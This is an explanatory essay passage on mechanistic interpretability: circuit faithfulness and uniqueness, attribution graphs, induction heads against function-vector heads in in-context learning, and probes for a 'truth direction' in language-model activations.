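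Researchers can also test this kind of reasoning on a machine that people understand completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to the 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in an almost identical version, the Atari video game system. They used a simulation of all 3,510 of its transistors. For behaviour, they had the chip run the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

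Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time in a simulated microprocessor and checked whether each of three video games still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Each of the remaining 385 was necessary for some games but not others. Some of these were necessary for only one game, so a neuroscientist might conclude that the chip contains a "Donkey Kong transistor".

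Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors belong to simple parts such as adders, which the chip uses for many different programs. One game happened to depend on a particular transistor and the other two did not. With a fourth game, the list of "Donkey Kong transistors" would probably have changed.

This chip is literally made of circuits, with separable parts and a correct wiring diagram, and the experiment still produced the wrong names. The ablations were perfect, but the problem was that each game uses many of the chip's functions at once. Jonas and Kording think the results would have been more meaningful if the chip had repeated a single operation. Interpretability researchers can choose much simpler tasks than a video game. But the name "negative name mover" shows that a simple task can also mislead, because a researcher who tests only one task can't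 tell a specialised component from a general one.

### Testing the circuit hypothesis

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turned some of the word's implications into statistical tests. In the equivalence test, the circuit and the whole model should each do better than the other on about half of the examples. In the independence test, the performance of what remains after removing the circuit should be unrelated to the whole model's performance. In the minimality test, removing any connection should do more damage than removing one that the researchers added at random.

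The tests covered six circuits. Programmers had deliberately built two of them into tiny networks, so the results on those two show whether the tests can recognise a real circuit.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two built-in circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence (induction) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Predicting variable names in Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
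| Choosing the indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Completing "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that failed every test are the only ones from GPT-2 small. The others come from much smaller networks, where a clean circuit is easier to find. The indirect-object circuit still reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits that contained up to 90% of the model's connections. But Shi and colleagues could delete about 20% of its connections, and about half of those in the circuit for later years, without making either less faithful.

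Wang and colleagues had reported that every head in their circuit mattered. This doesn't contradict the failed minimality test, because Wang and colleagues tested whole heads, and only after removing other heads, while Shi and colleagues tested single connections.

### A score that depends on the method

Faithfulness scores also depend on how they are measured, so a figure like 87% is less reliable than it looks. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation method. They then tested the indirect-object circuit in several reasonable ways. Its score could fall below 0%, where the circuit gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one, or rise above 100%, where it favored the right name more strongly than the whole model does.

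Wang and colleagues drew their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, which fits the diagram better, the typical score was well over 100%. The circuit also did better on sentences that put the names in one order than in the other. Scores for single sentences varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent. This can happen when the whole model barely prefers either name. If the model favours a name by 0.02 and the circuit favours it by 4, the circuit scores 20,000%. The average can therefore be close to 100% even if the circuit overshoots on some sentences and fails on others.

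A better measure would resolve some of this, but Miller and colleagues also point out that the choice of ablation changes the task, and therefore the circuit. If a researcher ablates a head by setting its output to zero, the circuit has to include the components that signal that a name should come next. If the researcher instead uses averages from similar sentences, those averages already carry that information, and the circuit only has to determine which name is correct. "The circuit for indirect object identification" is therefore an incomplete description until someone specifies the ablation. The passes and failures in the table above also depend on one experimental set-up.

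### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even with a fixed method, there may be more than one answer. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can single out one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in this sense. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit in it.

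The researchers found 85 circuits that did the task perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 ways to assign logical operations to its neurons that matched the neurons' activations. The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms. One computes "A or B, but not both", and the other computes "A without B, or B without A". Both matched the network perfectly under interventions, each in several places.

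The number of explanations grew with the size of the network and fell when the network had to learn several tasks at once. The second result suggests the problem may be milder in language models, which learn a great many tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are toys, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models should explain why. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that it does, by proving that circuits with little in common can be faithful to the same behaviour.

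Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found the problem in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They used a simple copying task, in which the model reads a sequence such as "A B C D", later sees "A B C" again and has to predict "D". They varied only how common the tokens were in the model's training data and ran an automated search for the circuit each time, which produced 75 circuits across five models.

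The circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common ones and contained different connections. But when Makou and colleagues tested each circuit on the other tokens, the connections that seemed special to one group helped with all of them. Without this test, a researcher could easily have named one the "rare-word circuit". In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. Repeated searches with the same kind of tokens also found different circuits. Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization". To check that their tests could detect real specialisation, they trained small models that used separate components for two rules, and the tests detected the separation.

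Researchers can also mistake two mechanisms for one. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) mixed examples of two tasks that a model handles in different ways and searched for one circuit. The resulting circuit contained both mechanisms and was about as faithful as the separate circuits for each task. So the number of distinct circuits found doesn't prove how many mechanisms the model uses, even if the circuits are faithful.

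Whether a circuit has one function also depends on the size of its parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components were consistent across examples of a task, but that different tasks used largely the same components. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples, so neither kind was like a stable device with one function.

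### Attribution graphs

Since 2025, many researchers have looked for the steps behind one answer to one prompt, instead of a circuit for a whole task. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* introduced a widely used method for doing this. It replaces the model's layers of neurons with a transcoder, a second network trained to imitate them using features that are easier to interpret. Researchers then calculate how much each active feature contributes to the others and to the output, and show the results in an "attribution graph", a diagram with the words of the prompt at one end and the possible next words at the other.

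Presenting an attribution graph is a narrower claim than presenting "the circuit for indirect object identification", since the graph covers one prompt. In *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic wrote that the graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps behind an output. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of why attention heads attend where they do.

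The graph shows the replacement network, which may not work like the original model. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to an image generator, therefore compares the graph's predictions with the effects of ablating the same features in the original model. The names in the graph are a separate problem. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *ADAG* that all earlier work relied on people to judge each feature's role by looking at examples. They propose to automate the descriptions and base them on how each feature affects the output as well as on what activates it.

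Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, examined a recent example. Researchers at Goodfire had asked Qwen3-32B a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar". They used an attribution graph to pick out 18 neurons as a "Lion King" group. Removing these neurons made the model answer "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons made little difference.

Yavuz didn't have those 18 neurons, so he looked for similar groups of 12 in three smaller models and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. He used riddles that take two steps, such as from the film to its hero, Simba, and from Simba to the villain. Copying in the 12 neurons' activations from a question about the first step usually made the model give that step's answer, such as "Simba". Often a few of the neurons were enough. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the answer, two subsets with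 no neuron in common could each change it. Copying activations from an unrelated riddle also weakened the correct answer considerably, so part of the effect was disruption.

Another of his experiments shows more clearly how a name can mislead. In a small model that answered questions about capital cities, he found 12 neurons whose removal reduced its preference for the correct answer by 27%. The effect held for rephrased and new questions, and removing random neurons did almost nothing. When he replaced the 12 neurons' activations with those from a question about a different capital, almost nothing changed. Their activations were nearly the same whatever the question, so they apparently supplied a constant that the model needs and carried no information about any particular capital. The comparison with random neurons, which many papers rely on, couldn't have revealed this, so somebody could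 reasonably have called them "capital-city neurons".

### Does a circuit have to be unique?

A defender of circuits can reply that explanations don't have to be unique or complete to be useful. Méloux and colleagues take this reply seriously, noting that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. If a circuit lets people predict or change what a model does, it may not matter that another circuit exists.

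A circuit seems useful for many purposes even if it is incomplete or isn't the only one that fits. Wang and colleagues used their incomplete circuit to predict that repeating both names would confuse GPT-2 small. McDougall and colleagues explained about three-quarters of one head's effect, which was enough to show that its old name was too narrow. Any of Yavuz's overlapping groups of neurons would be adequate for someone who only wants to turn "Scar" into "Simba".

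The reply doesn't work for someone who wants to remove a behaviour or prove that it is absent, because that requires a complete circuit. Removing the three name movers seemed likely to stop GPT-2 small from choosing the right name, but it reduced the gap by only 5%. Uniqueness matters when a researcher claims that the model uses one algorithm and not another, rather than just that the algorithm describes its behaviour well.

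Some researchers have started to define "circuit" more modestly. Makou and colleagues object to phrases such as "the IOI circuit" (IOI means indirect object identification) because they encourage people to overlook other, equally good circuits. They use "circuit" only for a small part of a network that recovers "a substantial fraction" of its performance on a task. This definition is operational, but applying it still requires a threshold for "substantial" and a choice of ablation.

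*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes a current benchmark that includes the Mary-and-John task for four language models. A method ranks all the parts of the model by importance. The benchmark then keeps the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and so on up to the whole model, measures faithfulness each time, and combines the results into one score. A method can therefore score well without anyone deciding which parts belong to the circuit.

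## Induction heads: a copying pattern named after inductive reasoning

Some of the attention heads in the Mary-and-John circuit already had a name when Wang and colleagues found them. In 2021 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic had described "induction heads" in small transformers with two layers of attention heads and no layers of neurons. An induction head helps a model continue a sequence that has already appeared in the text. A year later, a larger Anthropic team proposed that these heads might account for most in-context learning, in which a model uses material in its prompt to get better at a task, without any change to its weights. Later experiments support the proposal for repeated text but much less for learning a task from examples.

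### How a model repeats "Dursley"

The name "Dursley" in the first Harry Potter book reaches a model as three tokens, "D", "urs" and "ley". Suppose the name has appeared once and the text has now got as far as "Mrs Durs". Two heads in different layers work together to complete it:

1. At the first "ley", a **previous-token head** in an early layer stored the information that the token before it was "urs".
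2. At the second "urs", the **induction head** in a later layer looks for a position where the stored token is "urs". It finds the first "ley", attends to it and raises the logit of "ley".

Researchers write this rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. It works for any two tokens, including nonsense, so the heads can't be relying on a memorised table of common pairs. An ordinary one-layer transformer can't do it, because the induction head needs the output of the previous-token head from an earlier layer.

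Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) write in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads "are named by analogy to inductive reasoning." If B followed A earlier in a text, someone reasoning inductively would expect B to follow A again. The analogy is accurate, but people usually mean more by inductive reasoning. Someone who sees ten white swans and concludes that all swans are white has formed a rule that covers swans they have never seen. In the A and B example, the head finds an earlier case and repeats what came next. The name "induction head" therefore also suggests that the head might help a model infer a general rule from examples.

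Olsson and colleagues hypothesized that induction heads in large models might also match things that are similar but not identical, which they called "analogical sequence copying". For example, suppose a French word A* is followed by B*, and the English word for A* appears later in the text. A head could locate the earlier A* and raise the probability that the English word for B* comes next.

### Two definitions

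Elhage and colleagues had worked out the two-head mechanism from the weights of a small model. This was too hard in large models, and Olsson and colleagues admitted that the earlier work had been "a bit vague on the exact definition". They switched to an operational definition, in which a researcher shows the model a sequence of random tokens twice. A head counts as an induction head if it does two things during the second copy:

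- It attends to the token that came next in the first copy (prefix matching).
- It raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

For a sequence of $n$ tokens, one version of the prefix-matching score is

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} A_{n+i,\;i+1},$$

where $A_{j,k}$ is the share of the head's attention at position $j$ that goes to position $k$. A head that always attends to the right token scores 1.

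This definition specifies what a head does on random tokens but not how. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that some induction heads in GPT-2 use a different mechanism, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the next position.

*Some common confusion about induction heads*, an essay by a researcher who had spent six months at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how people switch between the definitions. An introduction to induction heads might explain the two-head mechanism, then add that these heads may account for most in-context learning. But researchers worked out the mechanism in tiny models, while the claim about learning covers any head in a large model that scores well on random tokens. The researcher had met many people who wrongly believed that the mechanism had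 also been worked out in large models.

The two-head account is incomplete even for small models. Redwood Research tested it with a method called causal scrubbing, in which researchers keep only the information that should matter under a hypothesis and replace the rest with information from an unrelated text. They used a two-layer model and text in which copying is often useful. When they gave the induction heads an unrelated text, the model's loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213. Restoring only the information the heads should need under the two-head account recovered 35% of that difference. More complicated hypotheses, which let the heads use the last three tokens, for instance, and information from other early heads, recovered 86% to 91%. Redwood asked some of the researchers who wrote the induction-heads paper to guess the result for the two-head account. Their guesses were roughly right, so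 they evidently hadn't thought the account was complete.

A high score on random tokens is also weak evidence of what a head does in ordinary text. Two of the name movers in Wang and colleagues' circuit are in the top 10% of GPT-2 small's heads for both prefix matching and copying, so the operational definition would count them as induction heads. In the Mary-and-John sentences, they instead copy the name that the S-inhibition heads direct their attention to. The essay suggests that some heads do complicated things with natural text but default to copying when the tokens are random and there is no other structure to use.

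### Six arguments

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models and ablated heads more than 50,000 times. To measure in-context learning, they compared the model's loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage:

$$\Delta = L_{50} - L_{500}.$$

If the model uses earlier tokens to predict later ones, its loss should be lower on the 500th token than on the 50th, making the difference, $\Delta$, positive. In models with more than one layer, $\Delta$ rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct 500th token about $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$ times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Induction heads formed while $\Delta$ was rising.

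"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" offers six arguments that induction heads account for *most* in-context learning. The table shows the grade it gives each argument for that claim. A dash means that it gives no grade.

| Argument | Small models with only attention heads | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear at the same time in training | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
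| Changing the architecture so that induction heads form earlier makes in-context learning appear earlier too | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Ablating induction heads greatly reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | – |
| Some induction heads also do more abstract things, such as translation | – | Plausibility |
| The known mechanism should help with in-context learning and could extend to abstract patterns | Weak, mechanistic | – |
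| Large models look like small ones on all these measurements | – | Analogy |

The architectural experiment let each head mix information about the previous token into the current one, which is normally the role of a previous-token head. With this change, even one-layer models could form induction heads, and their in-context learning improved sharply, which it hadn't done in the standard architecture. This shows that induction heads are enough to raise $\Delta$, but a large model may have other ways to raise it.

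"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" bases its argument about abstract behaviour on heads in a model with 13 billion parameters. One head that passed the random-token test also attended to the matching words when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another was tested on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the correct type. These examples cover only a few heads, and a head that can both copy and translate may not use the same mechanism for both.

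Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that they had no ablations for their full-scale models and only about 15 snapshots of each one's training. They also suggested a common cause. The sudden change might occur when a model learns to use one layer's output in another, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible. They called the evidence for large models "a circumstantial case" and published it partly to encourage others to report similarly inconclusive evidence.

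### What counts as in-context learning

Many people instead use "in-context learning" to mean doing few-shot tasks, in which a prompt gives several examples and the model has to continue the pattern, as in "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:". The answer, Cairo, isn't in the prompt, so literal copying can't produce it. Researchers call tasks like this abstractive, and call a task extractive if its answer is in the prompt.

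Olsson and colleagues knew about both meanings and chose the loss measure because it doesn't depend on a particular choice of tasks, but they noted that it "fails to isolate specific behaviors of interest". In their own example, the model got much better at completing "The Dursleys" during the sudden change in training, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A model can therefore improve a lot on $\Delta$ by learning that texts repeat themselves. In one large training set, 31.7% of tokens complete a pair of tokens that has already occurred in the same passage.

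In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that the two measures don't always move together, so the choice between them matters. They recommend calling $\Delta$ the "token-loss difference" and keeping "in-context learning" for few-shot tasks.

### Function-vector heads

By then researchers had a rival explanation. In 2023 Eric Todd and colleagues, and separately Roee Hendel and colleagues, found that a model forms a compact representation of the task that a few-shot prompt demonstrates. Todd's team called it a "function vector". Adding the vector for "antonyms" to a model's activations can make the model produce antonyms without any examples in the prompt.

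To find the heads that carry this information, Yin and Steinhardt followed Todd's method. They average a head's output over many prompts for one task, such as naming capitals. Then they shuffle the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task ("Greece: Beijing, China: Athens"), and replace the head's output with the average. The head's score is the increase in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

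$$S_{FV} = p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt},\ a := \bar{a}) - p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt}).$$

A high function-vector score means that the head's output alone helps the model identify the task. Yin and Steinhardt compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, taking the top 2% of heads by each score in each model. Seven models had no head in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the two scores were related, since function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

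They then ablated heads and measured accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. Ablating induction heads reduced accuracy more than ablating random heads did, as earlier studies had found. But some of the ablated heads also had high function-vector scores. When they left the top function-vector heads intact, ablating induction heads in models with more than a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as much as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while leaving the top induction heads intact still reduced accuracy a lot.

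The result for token-loss difference was the opposite. In models above 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads had the larger effect, although the gap narrowed as models grew. So Olsson and colleagues may well have been right about the quantity they measured, but their result doesn't carry over to few-shot learning in larger models. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head mattered about equally for few-shot accuracy.

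Papers that cite this work often blur these distinctions. A 2026 paper on serial recall cites Yin and Steinhardt among studies showing that induction heads are important for in-context learning, though it adds that abstract tasks may depend on function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt describe the 2022 paper as a study of attention-only models with one to three layers. This description omits most of the paper's 34 models and understates the evidence for the original claim.

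Other studies suggest that few-shot learning takes more than matching and copying. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) traced five tasks through Gemma-2 2B and found that lower layers represent each example in the context of the previous ones, before higher layers combine them. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) trained models to infer a task from examples and found that this ability developed in several phases, each with a different circuit, rather than in one sudden change.

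### Do function-vector heads need induction heads first?

Yin and Steinhardt also found evidence in favour of induction heads. In the seven models whose training they could follow, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, and those scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. They found no heads that changed in the opposite direction. Few-shot accuracy began to rise around the time induction heads appeared.

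They speculate that learning to copy helps a model later learn to represent tasks, with some of the same heads switching from one to the other. If this is right, induction heads could be important for developing few-shot learning even though a trained model hardly needs them for it. But some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, and copying could come first without being necessary. To find out, researchers would have to interfere with induction heads during training.

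Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same text. For one, called Hapax after the Greek term for a word that occurs only once, they ignored the loss on every token that completed a repeated pair. These tokens stayed in the model's input, but training did not push it to predict them.

Hapax's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads had prefix-matching scores above 80%, compared with one in Hapax. Six of Hapax's ten highest-scoring heads reduced the probability of the token they should have copied.

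Hapax still learned abstractive tasks, and at about the same point in training. In the revised version of the study, *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2026), Hapax did better on 13 of the 22 tasks where the two models differed significantly. When the researchers removed examples that shared the correct answer, Hapax did better on 26 of 28. Function-vector heads also developed and still mattered for these tasks.

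The figure of 26 out of 28 probably overstates how well Hapax does. Only new pairs counted in its training, so it would have learned to avoid repeating earlier answers. That helps on tasks where the correct answer never appears among the examples, but hurts on tasks where it does. In the 2025 version, Hapax scored 42.3% on naming capitals, compared with 29.6% for the ordinary model, but only 15.8% on judging whether a text is positive or negative, compared with 64.1%. Guessing between the two labels would score about 50%, so Hapax often gave neither label.

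The experiment also reduced induction without eliminating it. A stricter version, which ignored 52.5% of tokens, produced a model that did better than the ordinary one on only 7 of 24 tasks, or 16 of 26 when the examples excluded the correct answer. That model had much less text to learn from, so its weaker result is hard to interpret. Together, the experiments are good evidence that a model doesn't need many strong induction heads, or the sudden change in which they normally form, to learn abstractive tasks. They don't show whether it needs a few weak ones, or whether the result holds for larger models.

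### Copying tokens and copying meanings

The hypothesis of "analogical" copying has held up better than the claim about in-context learning as a whole, but this kind of copying seems to need different heads. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy whole words, including words split into several tokens, such as "waxwing" ("w", "ax" and "wing"). An ordinary induction head attends to the next token it has to copy. They found other heads that attend to the end of the word, where models tend to store the meaning of the whole, and called them "concept induction heads".

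They ablated both kinds in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Llama-2-7b, ablating the ordinary token heads stopped the model from copying nonsense but left translation intact. Ablating the concept heads reduced its accuracy at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but not at literal copying. The model could still copy English words after either ablation, presumably because it can use either route. With 32 token heads ablated, it paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat exactly. Pythia-6.9b gave a less clear result for the token heads, and the separation was weaker for single-token words.

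Feucht and colleagues took the idea of two routes from research on reading. Some people with brain injuries can understand a printed word but not sound it out, and one patient read "canary" as "parrot". The comparison suggested how a model would behave if one route were damaged, and the model's paraphrasing matched that behavior.

Concept heads and function-vector heads also have different effects. When the researchers copied concept-head outputs from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt about "child" into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt, the model produced the Chinese word for "child". Copying function-vector head outputs between translation prompts changed the output language but kept the word's meaning. The two kinds may still be related, because in both Llama models a single head had the highest score on both measures.

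### When simple copying was the better explanation

Core Francisco Park and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model could learn a map from its prompt. They arranged 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "milk", in a four-by-four grid. The prompt they gave the model, Llama-3.1-8B, contained only a long random walk in which each word was next to the previous one on the grid. After about a thousand words, the model gave roughly 90% of its probability to valid next steps. When the researchers plotted its activations for the 16 words, the points also formed a grid. They concluded that the model reorganises its representations of the words to match the meaning the prompt gives them, and that this lets it do the task.

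Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, points out that the model doesn't need a map. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the walk, the two words are next to each other on the grid, so repeating "bird" after "apple" is always a valid step. Ablating the top four induction heads reduced accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.60, and ablating 32 reduced it to 0.40. Ablating 32 random heads only reduced it to about 0.85.

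The grid in the activations also has a simple explanation. Previous-token heads add information about the last word to the current one, and in this task the last word is always a neighbour. Arditi gave each of the 16 words a random vector and added the average of its neighbours' vectors:

$$\tilde{e}_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j,$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of words next to word $i$. After one such step, the plot showed a clear grid. In the language model, ablating induction heads damaged performance but left the grid intact, while ablating previous-token heads disrupted both. So the model can have the grid and still do the task badly, which is hard to square with the idea that the grid is what makes it succeed.

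Arditi's toy calculation doesn't explain why the grid appears only after many words, since previous-token heads are active from the start. The result also covers only one task, for which copying pairs is enough, and other changes in a model's representations may be more useful to the model. But the result shows why a precise account of induction heads is useful. Arditi used "induction" only for recalling pairs, which gave a definite prediction about which heads to ablate, whereas "reorganising representations" could describe almost any change.

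### Comparisons with human memory

Induction heads have also prompted comparisons with episodic memory, the memory of particular experiences. When people study a list of words and recall them in any order, they tend to follow one word with another from nearby in the list, more often a later word than an earlier one. Psychologists explain this with the contextual maintenance and retrieval model, in which each word becomes linked to a slowly changing context:

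$$t_i = \rho\, t_{i-1} + \beta\, t_i^{\text{in}}.$$

Here $t_i$ is the context at word $i$, $t_i^{\text{in}}$ is what that word contributes, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the context changes. Recalling a word brings back its context, which then cues the words around it.

Li, Benna and colleagues showed in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) that this memory model has much the same structure as the induction mechanism that passes on positions. They also fitted the memory model to the attention of individual heads in 12 language models. For the 20 strongest induction heads, its average error was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell curve with the same number of adjustable parameters. In most of the language models, ablating the 10% of heads that best fitted the memory model worsened in-context learning more than ablating random heads did. But the researchers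 measured in-context learning with the token-loss difference, and they acknowledge that some other property of these heads could be responsible.

The resemblance is weaker in what models output. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, gave eight models 500 common words in random order, then repeated one from the middle. A person's recall would fall off gradually on both sides of that word. Five of the models showed a sharp peak at the very next word and hardly any preference for other neighbours, which is more like reciting a list in order than free recall. The two Llama models had little preference for any word, and one version of Mistral mostly repeated the word it had just seen. Ablating 100 induction heads greatly reduced the next-word peak in the models that had one, while ablating random heads usually raised it.

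Both studies support a link between induction heads and the order of items in a list, but the term "episodic memory" also suggests remembering an event that happened to you, which neither study tested.

### What the name encouraged and what it may have delayed

The name probably encouraged researchers to look for abstract versions of copying, although this is an inference. Olsson and colleagues had another reason to look, because a rule that works for any two tokens might also work for more abstract things. Later researchers kept the word for heads that do much more than repeat a token. These include concept induction heads, "semantic" induction heads, which encode relations between words, and "symbolic" induction heads, which Feucht and colleagues regard as function-vector heads under another name. Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, uses "induction" for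 the middle stage of a circuit that learns abstract rules, and finds that injecting a function vector can largely replace that stage. Some of these mechanisms are not versions of [A][B] … [A] → [B], so the shared name would mislead a reader who knows only the original definition.

It is harder to say whether the name delayed anything. "Induction" sounds like an explanation of how a model gets from examples to a rule, so people may have felt less need to look for a separate mechanism for few-shot tasks. But early ablation studies found that removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy, and nobody could separate them from function-vector heads before 2023. The two meanings of "in-context learning" probably caused more confusion than "induction" did. If both terms were replaced, as McDermott recommended, "induction heads drive in-context learning" would become "heads that copy repeated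 text make later text easier to predict", which few people would have taken as an explanation of how a model works out that the next answer is Cairo.

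## Truth directions: does a model represent what is true?

An induction head copies what followed the current word earlier in the text, whether or not it was true. But a model might predict text better if it also kept track of which statements are true. Since 2022 several teams have looked for a "truth direction", a line in the space of activations with true statements towards one end and false ones towards the other. They usually train a probe, as in the earlier refusal example, but on statements that are clearly true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Japan". The activations $h$ come from one layer, usually at the last word or the full stop, when the model has processed the whole statement. The probe is $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and the vector $w$ is the candidate truth direction.

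If the probe also works on new statements, $w$ separates true statements from false ones of that kind. The name "truth direction" also suggests that the model represents truth itself.

### "Knows When It's Lying"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a classifier on activations for 6,084 true and false statements about six topics, including cities, animals and companies. The classifier was a small neural network, so it didn't yield a single direction. They always tested it on a topic left out of its training. At the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for the model OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA-2-7b. On 245 statements that OPT-6.7b had written, accuracy was only 56% to 64%, depending on the layer, but it rose to between 65% and 71% when they tuned the threshold for calling a statement true.

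The title mentions knowing and lying, but the paper usually puts "knows" and "believes" in quotation marks, and its explanation of why models write false statements describes something closer to a slip than a lie. A model produces one token at a time and can't go back. It might write "Pluto is the smallest", because Pluto used to be the smallest planet, and then have no easy way to finish the sentence correctly. GPT-4 finished it with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false.

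In the first version of their abstract, from April 2023, Azaria and Mitchell wrote "we hypothesize" that a model's internal state can reveal whether a statement is truthful. In the published version, they wrote "we provide evidence" instead. The results justify the stronger wording, but both versions had "Lying" in the title.

### Contrast-consistent search

A probe trained on labels learns to predict what people have labelled as true, and people can't label questions they can't answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

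For each question they make a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x^-$). They subtract the average "Yes" activations from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activations from every "No" text, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. Then they look for the probe with the lowest average value of

$$L = \underbrace{\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}.$$

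The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 to everything, so the confidence term penalises it unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. Here are four possible results for the question about cats:

| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency | Confidence | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | Yes |
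| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | None |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | None |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | No |

The first and last rows have the same loss but opposite answers, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction is "true". Burns and colleagues described a way to decide this without labels, but in their evaluation they used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy, so a CCS probe can't score below 50%.

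On ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This reduced the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 80%. This is their best evidence that a probe can find something different from a model's answers, but it comes from a single model, because most of the others weren't misled.

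### What else the direction could track

Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would be consistent in this way. But many properties coincide with truth on ordinary test statements. The table lists some, with examples that would distinguish each from truth.

| Property | Example | Is it true? | What a probe for the property would answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What most people would say | "Lightning never strikes the same place twice" | No | True |
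| What a particular speaker believes | "This review is positive", about a scathing review that Alice thinks is positive | No | True |
| How probable the sentence is | "The city of Paris is not in France" | No | True |
| Whether it sounds like a textbook assertion | An invented fact in the style of an encyclopaedia | No | True |

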